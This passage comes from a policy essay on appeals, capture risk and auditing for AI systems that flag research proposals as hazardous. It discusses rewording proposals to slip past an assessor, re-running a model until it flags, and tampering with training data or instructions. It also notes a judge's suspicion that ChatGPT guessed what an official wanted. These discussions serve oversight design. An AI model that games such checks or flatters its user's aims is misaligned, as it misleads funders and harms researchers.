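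The order was an emergency ruling, so it isn't final. In practice it probably favors challenges to a whole screening system over challenges to a single flag. That has some merit, since a faulty threshold affects many people. But a researcher flagged because of a simple misreading of the proposal needs a faster correction than either court provides.

### What European law adds

European law bases its protections on a person's right to information about themselves, so a researcher doesn't need to own a grant to be protected. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, limits decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect a person. Where it allows such decisions, the person can usually demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

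The EU's highest court explained the right to reasons in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because an automated credit check suggested the customer couldn't pay. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the system had actually applied to their data. A complicated formula would not be enough, because an ordinary person couldn't understand it. Explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough. A company that claims its methods are trade secrets has to give them to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

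A hazard score is about a project, but it would probably count as personal data when attached to a named applicant. The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that an examiner's comments on an exam paper are personal data about the candidate, and an assessor's comments on a proposal are quite similar. In 2023 it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. An AI company that scores proposals for a funder might therefore owe applicants an explanation directly.

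The word "alone" leaves a large gap. Most of these rules no longer apply if a program officer reads the yogurt proposal and thinks about it before confirming the flag. The case is harder to classify if the officer approves a hundred flags in an hour. EU countries can also restrict the rights for reasons of national security.

Britain's version of these rules, revised in 2025, gives people the right to contest significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. CRANE's rejected applicants might have used this right, although it is debatable whether losing a chance at £50,000 is significant enough.

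Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a right to an explanation of some decisions that people make with the help of AI. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies only to certain high-risk uses listed in the act, such as hiring, credit and access to public benefits. Research funding isn't on the list, so the right wouldn't normally cover hazard assessments of proposals.

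Article 86 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the main rules for the listed high-risk systems until December 2, 2027. The postponement doesn't name Article 86, but the article depends on the postponed definition of a high-risk system, so it will probably have little effect before then.

### When the evidence is secret

An appeal is much harder if the flag rests on evidence the researcher isn't allowed to see, which could easily happen under the 2026 policy. No public case concerns a secret hazard assessment, so the best comparisons are cases about travel bans and foreign investment.

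Rahinah Ibrahim's case shows how a trivial error can persist in a secret file. Police arrested Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, at San Francisco's airport in January 2005 because her name was on the No Fly List. An FBI agent had misread a form and ticked the wrong boxes. The government fought her lawsuit for years and invoked state secrets, and the agent learned of his mistake only when Ibrahim's lawyers questioned him in 2013. Anyone able to ask what the listing was based on might have found the error quickly.

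In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), thirteen US citizens and permanent residents challenged the same list. The government would neither confirm nor deny that they were on it, so they had to guess at the accusations when they filed written complaints. A federal judge in Oregon applied the *Mathews* test and ruled the process unconstitutional. The government had to tell people whether they were on the list and give them reasons specific enough to answer. If the reasons were classified, it could write an unclassified summary or show them to a lawyer with a security clearance. Within four months, the government told seven of the thirteen that they weren't on the list.

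Despite this victory, the government could still withhold information case by case. In 2019 an appeals court accepted that the government had told the remaining plaintiffs enough.

The property dispute in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) began when Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon near airspace that the US Navy used. CFIUS, the committee that checks foreign investments for security risks, objected, and President Obama ordered the company to sell. An appeals court in Washington held that the government should first have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it reply. The court didn't require the government to show the classified evidence, and it didn't question the president's judgment of the danger.

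The *Ralls* rule would let a flagged researcher see much of a hazard assessment, because most of it is usually unclassified. The proposal is the researcher's own, and the AI's score and reasons don't become secret when an intelligence agency adds classified material. But Ralls already owned the wind farms, and an applicant for a new grant would struggle to show a comparable property interest.

The usefulness of an unclassified summary depends on how specific it is. The yogurt microbiologist can't answer "concerns about foreign links", but if the summary says "a member of your team worked at a military institute in 2019", they can reply that this was a different person with the same name. The more specific summary may reveal a little about what an agency knows, but it seldom has to reveal how the agency found out.

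Britain also uses security-cleared lawyers called special advocates, originally in immigration cases involving national security. The advocate reads the secret file and argues on the person's behalf. After reading it, the advocate normally needs permission to discuss the case with that person. British and European judges have therefore required, in cases about serious restrictions on liberty, that the person know enough of the accusation to give the advocate useful instructions.

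A lawyer alone wouldn't be much help in challenging a hazard assessment, because the mistake is likely to be scientific. Few lawyers would think to mention, for example, that people already eat the bacteria in question. The advocate would also need a cleared scientist from the right field, and there may not be one. A partial solution is to interview the researcher at length about every organism, method and collaborator in the proposal before anyone opens the secret file. The advocate would then have most of the answers without revealing which question mattered.

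If the government can't disclose even the gist of its evidence, the funder can still decline to pay for the project, but it shouldn't record the researcher as dangerous or pass the flag to other holders. The researcher would lose one grant if refused, but could be affected for decades by an accusation that nobody can answer.

### A workable appeal

A funder could combine the better parts of these systems without waiting for a court or a new law. Its appeal might work like this:

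1. The flag puts on hold only the experiments that caused it. If the project already has a grant, salaries and unrelated work continue.
2. Within ten working days, the funder tells the researcher about the flag. The notice gives the score, the threshold, the passages that caused concern and the reasons. It also lists everyone who has received the assessment, and says whether any secret evidence played a part.
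3. Two experts who had no role in the flag review it automatically. At least one knows the specific field. They read the proposal and write down a first opinion before they see the AI's score, so that the score doesn't anchor them.
4. The researcher has 30 days to reply in writing and can ask for a conversation. They can correct a fact, argue that the danger is unrealistic or offer to change the experiment. An offer to change it doesn't count as an admission.
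5. The experts decide within another 30 days and give written reasons. They can cancel the flag, approve the project with conditions or uphold the flag. Both must agree to cancel it, and if they disagree, a third expert looks for conditions that would make the project safe.
6. If the funder misses the deadline, the experiment stays on hold, but the funder has to pay the laboratory's costs until it decides.
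7. When the experts cancel a flag, the funder sends the correction to every holder on the list. It also searches for other proposals that the assessor flagged for the same reason, and reopens them.

The yogurt case would probably end at the third step. A dairy microbiologist would recognize the bacteria within minutes, and the other expert would have little reason to object.

The sixth step makes the funder pay for its own delay. If a flag lapsed automatically at the deadline, a slow office could release something dangerous. If the flag continued, the funder would have no reason to hurry, as the researchers in the 2025 suspensions found. Payment seems the best available compromise, although a funder with a tight budget may resist it.

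NIH has long let applicants appeal an ordinary peer review for bias, a conflict of interest, a lack of expertise or a factual error, but not because they disagree with the reviewers' scientific opinion. Appeals of hazard flags can't exclude disagreements of opinion, because a flag on an experiment that nobody has done yet is almost entirely an opinion.

AI companies could offer a similar review to scientists in their trusted-access programs, since they already know those scientists' names and employers. The US constitutional rules bind only governments, so companies would have to offer the review voluntarily unless lawmakers required it.

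### Whether reasons teach evasion

Security officials are likely to object that a researcher who learns why the assessor flagged a project also learns how to get the next version past it. An applicant can use these reasons, like published scoring rules, to reword the text and still run the same experiment.

This is a problem, and the European approach can make it worse. A credit agency can explain a refusal by stating what different data would have changed the result, and a customer who then pays off a debt becomes a better risk. The equivalent explanation for a hazard score might be that the proposal would have passed without the word "aerosol", but deleting the word doesn't change the experiment. Reasons should therefore describe changes to the experiment, such as using a weakened strain or leaving out the heat treatment. If an applicant makes such a change to get a lower score, and a later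 inspection confirms it, the project is safer.

An appeal is also a slow and conspicuous way to probe an AI assessor. Each attempt takes weeks, involves a named person at a known institution, and ends with two experts reading the proposal closely. Someone who wants to test fifty wordings would do much better running a similar model at home. The experts judge the experiment itself, so a wording that would fool the AI may not fool them.

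The objection is stronger when the reasons contain a dangerous idea that the researcher hasn't had. Suppose the assessor finds that a harmless-looking drying method would work unusually well on a particular pathogen. The notice can include the concern that the method might stabilize harmful species, which the microbiologist needs to know to reply. It can omit the pathogen's name and the reason the method suits it. If the appeal depends on those details, an expert can discuss them in person without creating a written record.

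In the few remaining cases, even a general reason would reveal too much, and the funder could treat these like cases of secret evidence. But designing the whole system around them would be a mistake. In the opening example, if the funder withheld reasons from everyone, nine people with dangerous projects would not learn why they were flagged, though most of them probably mean no harm and would want to know. About 100 people who were flagged by mistake would also be unable to explain the error.

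## How hazard labels can be used against rivals

The wrong flags in the examples so far were honest mistakes, and a good appeal can fix most of those. But a company can also gain from a flag that slows down a competitor, and a government may want one as a respectable reason to stop research it dislikes.

No public case shows anyone using an AI hazard assessment against a rival. The evidence comes from economics, from rules about other hazards, and from two disputes in which American officials labeled research. The officials used AI in only one of those disputes, and there the labels concerned diversity rather than danger.

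### A burden that everyone shares

Suppose each project costs a laboratory $1 million and clients pay $1.2 million for it. A new rule then requires every laboratory to assess its projects for hazards, employ a security officer and keep sensitive files in a locked room, which costs $2 million a year regardless of the laboratory's size. A large laboratory with 100 projects pays $20,000 per project, and a small one with four pays $500,000.

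| | Large laboratory | Small laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Projects a year | 100 | 4 |
| Cost of the rule per project | $20,000 | $500,000 |
| Yearly profit before the rule | $20 million | $0.8 million |
| Yearly profit after the rule, same prices | $18 million | loss of $1.2 million |
| Yearly profit after the rule, prices $50,000 higher | $23 million | loss of $1 million |

The small laboratory will probably close or stop doing this kind of work. With fewer competitors, the large one may be able to charge more. The rule costs the large laboratory $2 million too, but it still comes out ahead if it keeps its clients and raises its price by more than $20,000, which is less than 2% of its current price.

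The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described this strategy in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A company that sells below cost to drive out competitors loses money first and may never get it back. Raising competitors' costs can be profitable immediately, even if they all stay in business, because they have to charge more or produce less. In Salop and Scheffman's model, a dominant firm profits if the market price rises by more than its own average cost. Research grants don't have a market price, but a small group that stops applying leaves more money for everyone else.

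False flags add to the burden on small laboratories. If an assessor wrongly flags 5% of harmless projects, a large laboratory with 100 projects a year can expect about five flags and can move staff to the other 95 projects. A small laboratory with four projects has about a 19% chance of at least one flag, which would put a quarter or more of its work on hold and, unlike the large laboratory's flags, threaten its survival.

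A rule like this usually needs supporters who don't profit from it. In a 1983 article, the economist Bruce Yandle called the typical alliance between these supporters and those who do profit "bootleggers and Baptists", after laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers liked them because they removed legal competition for a day. Politicians could please both groups while citing only the Baptists' moral arguments.

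Regulatory capture means bending a rule or regulator to serve the interests of those it governs. Yandle's alliance makes capture hard to prove, because the moral argument for the rule may be sincere and correct. The bootleggers profit from closing the stores, but Sunday drinking may still do harm.

### Two rules that favored large firms

In 2007, the toy company Mattel recalled about two million toys because their paint contained too much lead. Congress responded in 2008 with a law that required independent laboratories to test children's products for lead and other hazards. The price of a test adds very little to each toy for a company that sells a million of them, but much more for somebody who carves 50 wooden trains. Small toymakers formed an association to protest.

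The law let large manufacturers use their own laboratories if they protected the testers from management pressure. In 2009, the regulator approved several laboratories owned by Mattel, whose recalls had helped bring about the law. Mattel could then test its own toys, while small toymakers with no history of lead problems had to pay outside laboratories. Congress exempted very small producers from some of the tests in 2011.

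Lead is poisonous to children, and nobody has shown that Mattel wanted to hurt small toymakers. The case shows that a justified hazard rule can still favor a large company, even one that caused the problem. Lawmakers can fix part of this later, but here the fix took three years, which was long enough for a small business to fail.

Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside technology suppliers more than 27,000 websites used before and after the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, took effect in 2018. In the week after it took effect, the websites' use of suppliers fell by 15% for EU visitors. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, and concentration in that market rose by 17%. Google, the largest supplier, hadn't asked for the law, so a rule can concentrate a market even when the leading firm didn't seek it.

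### AI companies and the charge of capture

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, says that Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, are pursuing regulatory capture. He argues that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily follow, which would eliminate startups and openly available models as competitors (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). The Washington Examiner likewise argues in *Anthropic Armageddon* that heavier regulation would entrench the company.

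The dispute grew in September 2026, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sacks told the companies to slow down without asking for anything in return, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He would rather rely on product liability than have a government office approve models.

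Under product liability, a company pays after its product has hurt someone. This spares a startup the cost of approval, but a startup that causes a catastrophe won't have the money to pay for the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less.

Some critics of Anthropic want more regulation than Sacks does. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous and allows that Amodei's concern may be genuine. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he questions whether the industry should police itself.

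The agreement among the companies also deserves some suspicion. If four leading firms all slow down, each keeps its place and can earn more from its existing models before paying for the next one. Cartels that limit output make money in much the same way. An agreement like this could be profitable even if it never harmed a small competitor.

#### The companies' reply

Amodei had already addressed the charge in August, after the investor Gavin Baker criticized Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks cohosts. Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow the leading companies while helping smaller ones, and that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training. He also argued, in a post that The Code reproduces, that fair institutions can spread power out, and that courts protect vulnerable people better than a mob does, though they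 may seem stuffy and elitist. Kahn largely agrees with him, noting that big restaurant chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

Exemptions are a good way to deal with fixed costs, if they last. In October, Sacks attacked a bill that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the bill treats a model as frontier AI if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Sacks said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

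This narrower complaint is stronger than his general one. By outside estimates, OpenAI's GPT-4 had passed that line by 2023, and computing keeps getting cheaper. If a training run of this size cost $16 million today and the price halved every two years, it would cost $1 million in eight years. Many small companies could then cross the line even if their models were far behind the best ones. A threshold based on revenue, or one that rises with the best models, would avoid most of this problem.

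*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed speed limits, along with risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators inside the companies. Audits and risk assessments have large fixed costs and could hurt small firms if the exemptions failed. A speed limit mostly restricts whoever is ahead, and a company that is a year behind can use the time to catch up, so the limits would probably hurt Anthropic more than they would hurt a startup.

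Anthropic has begun to apply some of this to itself. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) describes a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help improve the next one, and a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model. It also cites Reuters' observation that 14 days is far less than the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants in law. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news, which suggests investors didn't expect the plan to hurt the company much, though one morning's share price is weak evidence. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that by early December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for strict limits on the same day.

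#### What the companies' lobbying looks like

Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems policymakers pay attention to, thirteen direct advocacy, ten the industry's influence over academic research, and nine its control of information.

The experts mainly worried that capture would produce weak rules, no rules, or rules that stressed some goals at the expense of others, which is mostly the reverse of Sacks's fear. The interviews record informed opinion from two years ago rather than measured influence, but they fit what is known about OpenAI, which asked for a hazard label in general while resisting one on its own product. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked US senators to create an agency that would license powerful AI models. A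 month later, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 to keep general-purpose systems such as its own GPT-3 out of the "high-risk" category in the EU's AI Act.

The available evidence therefore supports checking each AI safety rule for fixed costs and for thresholds that will become outdated, but not the claim that such rules are mainly a plot against startups. The same check would apply to hazard assessments of research. Anthropic filters biology questions from outside scientists and also has its own drug discovery programs. If those programs could use unfiltered models while competing laboratories waited for approval, the filter would put those laboratories at a disadvantage, whatever the reason for it. There is no evidence that Anthropic has used its filters to gain an advantage in this way.

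### Code makers and the NSA, 1977–81

Governments also have rivals in research. The National Security Agency (NSA) reads foreign communications and protects American ones, and until the mid-1970s it had a near monopoly on serious American research into codes. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone could tap. A team at MIT produced a practical system of this kind the next year. Codes that the NSA couldn't break might soon be available to everyone, including foreign governments.

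The first public threat came in July 1977, when Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, the professional society that published much of the research on cryptography. He warned that presenting cryptography papers at international meetings could violate arms export laws. Meyer wrote as a private member of the society, and the NSA said it hadn't asked him to. At a conference that October, Martin Hellman presented two papers in place of the students who had worked on them, because Stanford's lawyers thought the university could defend a professor more easily than a student.

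The agency also intervened in research grants. In 1977, NSA officials told the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main public funder of the field, that the NSA had legal authority over cryptography research. An NSF official looked for such a law and couldn't find one, but the NSF still agreed to let the NSA comment on proposals. In 1980, the NSF told Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of the MIT system, that it wouldn't pay for part of his project because the NSA wanted to fund it. Adleman refused, fearing that the NSA could then keep his results secret. The NSF funded him after the story reached the press.

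In April 1978, at the NSA's request, the patent office issued secrecy orders on a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and a voice scrambler by Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle. Davida and Nicolai went to the press, and Davida's chancellor protested. The government lifted Davida's order within about two months and Nicolai's in October. Public protest worked quickly here, but it required inventors willing to discuss the orders openly.

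The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then tried persuasion. In February 1981, a study group under the American Council on Education proposed that authors send cryptography papers to the agency before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors were free to refuse. Davida, the only member to dissent, argued that the agency hadn't shown that open research did harm, and that even voluntary restraint would damage the field. Many authors took part over the following years, and the NSA asked for changes to only a small share of the papers.

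The NSA was an interested party, since it stood to lose its monopoly and some of its ability to read foreign messages. Its warning was partly true, because good public codes make spying harder. But the agency had little reason to count the benefits of those codes, which now protect bank payments, medical records and most of what people do online. In a 2014 interview with *Stanford Magazine*, Inman said that with hindsight he would have been more interested in how quickly the new systems could come into use.

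If the NSA had instructed an AI assessor in 1977 to consider only how a paper could harm intelligence gathering, the assessor might have repeated the agency's mistake. It could have scored every paper accurately and still given the wrong advice about publication.

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In spring 2025, American officials used an AI system to label research as related to "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) and then canceled the grants. Nobody claimed that the research was dangerous, but the case shows what can happen when officials can use a language model to label research they want to end.

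The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is the federal agency that funds history, philosophy, literature and similar fields. President Trump had ordered agencies to end grants related to DEI, so NEH staff rated every grant made since January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable. In March, two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team, took over. The judge in the case, McMahon (2026), notes in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* that neither man had any experience in government, grants or the humanities.

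One of them, Justin Fox, looked for more grants to cancel among those the staff had rated not applicable. He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and include an explanation in under 120 characters. According to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), he did this for 1,162 grants. He never gave the model a definition of DEI and testified that he didn't know how it interpreted the term. Neither he nor his colleague, Nate Cavanaugh, read the grant applications.

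ChatGPT answered yes for many projects that hardly anyone would put in this category:

- a project to recover damaged ancient writings attributed to Moses, because they gave insight into Jewish thought
- a history of how the plastics industry got cities to change their building codes
- a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs
- a method for digitizing old medical books with paper flaps, because it promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts"

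It also flagged an anthology of stories by Jewish writers about the Holocaust and a documentary about an 1873 massacre of Black Americans. Both projects concern minorities, but a work can describe a massacre without promoting a diversity policy.

McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had guessed what Fox wanted and answered accordingly. Nobody tested this, and the prompt may be enough to explain the results, since almost any project about people relates "at all" to diversity. An AI hazard assessor would have the same trouble if asked whether a biology proposal related at all to weapons.

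#### How little the labels mattered

ChatGPT's answers and NEH staff ratings together produced a list of 1,057 "DEI" grants. Fox and Cavanaugh then also canceled most of the roughly 400 other Biden administration grants, which neither the model nor the staff had flagged. In all, they listed 1,477 grants and kept about 40, such as the papers of George Washington. The canceled grants were worth more than $100 million.

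A better model wouldn't have saved many of these projects, because they lost their funding whether or not ChatGPT flagged them. For most of the flagged projects, the label mainly provided a written reason for the cut. Michael McDonald, the acting head of NEH, didn't know the reasons came from ChatGPT. He objected that some of them showed no connection to DEI, but Fox and Cavanaugh overruled him. They also told him they were under pressure "from the top", which Cavanaugh later admitted was untrue.

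The researchers knew even less, because the termination notice cited the president's agenda and gave no reason specific to their project. When they sued, the government first produced 27 documents as its complete record, and none of them mentioned AI. It produced the ChatGPT spreadsheets only after the judge ordered it to look again in December 2025, more than eight months after the cancellations. A microbiologist whose work was wrongly flagged might also have to sue to learn that an AI had assessed it.

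#### The ruling and the appeal

On May 7, 2026, in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the cancellations were unlawful for three reasons:

1. They violated the First Amendment, because the government had punished grantees for views it associated with DEI and for their perceived connection to the previous administration.
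2. They violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because officials had singled out projects by race, sex, religion and similar traits.
3. DOGE had no legal authority to cancel the grants.

The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination. McMahon compared this to a comedian's old line that the devil made her do it, in a passage quoted by SDNY Blog. Collins (2026) quotes her in *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* as writing, "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument for purposes of this project." She permanently barred the government from enforcing the cancellations. NEH had begun to restore the grants by the end of June, according to First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

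The government appealed on July 6 to the federal appeals court in New York, and the case was still open in late August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. On the day of the ruling, ACLS (2026) announced that the scholarly associations' separate appeal over the closure of NEH offices and programs was set for a hearing on May 29. McMahon's decision could therefore still change, and other trial judges don't have to follow it.

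Her point about the chosen instrument should also apply to hazard labels, so an agency couldn't escape responsibility for a biased flag by blaming the assessor. The ruling on authority would also help if White House staff took over decisions that Congress had given to a health agency.

The free speech argument would help flagged scientists much less. Judges are very suspicious of a government that punishes opinions, but a funder that refuses to pay for a virus experiment can say, usually truthfully, that it objects to the experiment and not to anyone's views. That defense makes danger a more useful pretext than diversity for an official who wants to stop research for political reasons. The researchers would need evidence of the real motive, and McMahon's case had unusually good evidence, including the officials' own emails and sworn testimony.

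### Telling suppression from honest caution

An observer rarely gets to read the emails, but several outward signs can help.

Uneven application is the easiest to test. An outsider who can query a funder's assessor could submit 200 proposals twice, changing only the laboratory's name. Suppose 12 are flagged only under a rival's name and two only under a favored laboratory's name. If names made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. The test would miss bias against particular topics, though. Fox's earlier keyword search included "gay" and "indigenous" but not "heterosexual" or "white", so it would have treated two applicants with the same project equally while singling out some subjects. An unequal share of flags doesn't by itself show bias, since one laboratory may do more dangerous work.

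Timing is weaker evidence. The NSA acted just after academics made their breakthroughs, which fits both jealousy and honest alarm. Amodei called for a slowdown when his company was ahead and about to sell shares, but also after several months of very rapid progress in AI. False urgency is stronger evidence, because someone who invents a deadline, as Fox and Cavanaugh did, probably expects to lose if others have time to check the argument. A real emergency can justify acting before a full review, but the review should follow soon, which didn't happen after the NIH suspensions of 2025.

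Conflicts of interest matter most when they are undisclosed. Lawmakers know that Anthropic sells AI, so they can discount what it says about regulation. They can't do this if a company secretly drafts a bill or funds the expert who testifies for it. For the same reason, anyone who reports a competitor's project as dangerous should have to disclose whether they are working on the same problem or have applied for the same funding.

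The best sign may be whether the accusers will apply the test to themselves. OpenAI's lobbying in Europe looks bad by this standard. Anthropic's 14-day wait looks better, though it is much shorter than the wait Amodei wants the law to require of everyone. Amodei could fairly reply that a law is necessary because a company that waits alone lets others pass it.

Even this sign can mislead when the test is much easier for the accuser. The large laboratory in the earlier example can readily accept the $2 million rule, since it costs the laboratory a tenth of its profit and puts its competitor out of business. It is fairer to compare what each laboratory gives up relative to its size.

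None of these signs proves intent, but if several appear together, a funder has good reason to set the label aside until neutral experts have reviewed the project.

### True warnings from interested parties

A rival's warning is weak evidence of danger, but it shouldn't make a project seem safer. Suppose that 10% of projects are dangerous. A neutral expert would report about 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones, so the expert's warning raises the chance of danger to 50%. A competitor would also report 90% of the dangerous projects, but would report 60% of the harmless ones because a report helps the competitor either way. The competitor's warning raises the chance to only about 14%. If the competitor reported every project, a warning would leave the chance at 10%.

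The motive behind the claim matters much less when others can check the reasons given for it. The chemical company DuPont was the world's largest maker of CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. Scientists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. DuPont resisted regulation for years, but it endorsed international limits in September 1986 and decided in 1988 to stop making CFCs.

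According to the American negotiator Richard Benedick, some people in European industry suspected that US companies had secretly developed substitutes for CFCs and wanted limits on CFCs in order to sell them. They had reason to suspect a commercial motive. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that regulation gave DuPont a chance to replace a cheap product with more profitable ones. But the danger was real. Independent scientists had measured the ozone hole over Antarctica and traced it to CFCs, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut them. The ozone layer is now slowly recovering. Europeans who dismissed the danger because DuPont might profit would have been wrong, and the damage to the ozone layer mattered far more than DuPont's profits.

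An interested party can also be right about a danger and propose a remedy that mainly helps itself. Suppose a rival dairy company tells the funder that the yogurt microbiologist's drying method could stabilize harmful bacteria, and recommends limiting such work to laboratories with a $2 million security program. The funder should have neutral experts check whether the method poses that danger. If they confirm it, they may find that leaving one species out of the experiments removes the risk at almost no cost.

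## Dividing control over the assessor and auditing it

A rival or hostile official who can influence the assessor doesn't need to report the yogurt project to anyone. They could steer the score, or what happens to it, at six points.

| Point of control | What misuse would look like | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Someone adds examples that teach the model to give one company's projects low scores | The training data, with a log of who added what |
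| Model version | The operator uses a more lenient model for some proposals | A fingerprint of the model, stored with every score |
| Instructions | After reading the yogurt proposal, an official adds a warning about drying methods | Dated copies of the full instructions |
| Threshold | The funder raises it from 0.7 to 0.82 because a favored project scored 0.81 | Dated copies of the threshold, and a list of the scores near it |
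| Choice of what to submit | A favored project never goes to the assessor, or a rival's goes through repeatedly until it gets a flag | A log of every run, checked against the funder's numbered list of applications |
| Choice of which results to pass on | Staff forward the flags on rivals' projects and keep back the others | The same log, checked against what the decision-makers received |

Repeated scoring is an easily overlooked way to get a desired result, because language models can give different answers to the same question, as GPT-4.1 did in the bioRxiv study. If a borderline proposal has a 20% chance of being flagged on each run, someone who runs the assessor five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one flag and can then show only that result.

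A log protects nobody if the people it might embarrass can edit it. The operator could immediately send a hash of each entry to an outside body, which could later detect a changed entry without being able to read the log. Sending full entries would create another list of dangerous projects that somebody could steal.

No funder is known to run a hazard assessor with safeguards like these. The evidence comes from crime laboratories, human grant review, and tests of AI models on other tasks.

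### Separating the jobs

In the humanities grants case, the official who wrote the question also ran ChatGPT and helped choose which grants to cancel. A safer arrangement would give four jobs to four groups:

- A committee of scientists and members of the public writes the criteria and sets the threshold before anyone submits a proposal.
- A technical office runs the model and keeps the log, but can't change the instructions.
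- The funder decides what to do about each flag.
- An appeals panel, which none of the others appoints, can reverse the funder's decision.

An official at the funder could still reject the yogurt project despite a low score, but would have to do so openly, and couldn't produce a high score without help.

Houston similarly created an independent forensic center after a notorious failure at its old crime laboratory. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* counts this independence among the center's most important features.

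Dividing control can fail if one authority appoints and pays everyone involved. Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* notes that every US institution now positioned to evaluate the leading models belongs to the executive branch. Those institutions have good reason to look for bias toward an AI company or a foreign state, but much less reason to look for bias toward the administration. AI companies also depend on the administration for contracts and chip export licenses, so they may do what it wants without being pressured. The foundation wants Congress to create its own evaluator, perhaps inside GAO. Such an evaluator would suit hazard assessments too, since the White House already has the final say over agencies' plans for the gain-of-function policy.

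Four groups need more staff and time than one, and small funders would probably have to share the groups. Each extra group that reads proposals could also leak them, though the criteria committee never needs to see any.

### Several models instead of one

Different models' mistakes overlap heavily, so running several models gives fewer independent opinions than the number of models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On 51 questions, all nine were wrong. If their errors were independent, this would be expected to happen less than once.

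A standard formula converts the overlap into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here the correlation r was 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the total above 1/r, or about 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, and the best single model did about as well as the majority. By the same measure, human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on three sets of questions.

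*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found somewhat less overlap, with ten models worth about 3.5 independent votes. Two models that differed only in the random starting point of their training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Using different models therefore reduces shared errors but doesn't eliminate them.

Using several models probably protects better against favoritism than against scientific mistakes. The models may all be wrong about yogurt bacteria because they were trained on the same papers, but there is no obvious reason OpenAI's model would favor Anthropic's drug programs. If Anthropic's model scored one of those programs 0.2 and four others scored it around 0.8, the funder would have good reason to ask why. The funder could use the median score, which one biased model can't move far unless the other scores are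 far apart, and send cases with widely differing scores to human experts.

Running five models costs roughly five times as much as running one, but still far less than an expert's time. A more serious drawback is that five companies might receive an unpublished proposal. The funder can avoid this by running openly available models on its own computers, though these are usually weaker than the best commercial ones.

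### Scoring without names

According to *Prestige over merit* (2025), institutional prestige is the most consistently documented advantage that an author's identity brings in human peer review. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) cites several studies in which language models also favored elite institutions and prominent authors. Those studies concern judgments of merit, and nobody seems to have measured whether prestige also affects hazard scores. It might make a famous university's virus experiment look safer than the same experiment at an unknown college.

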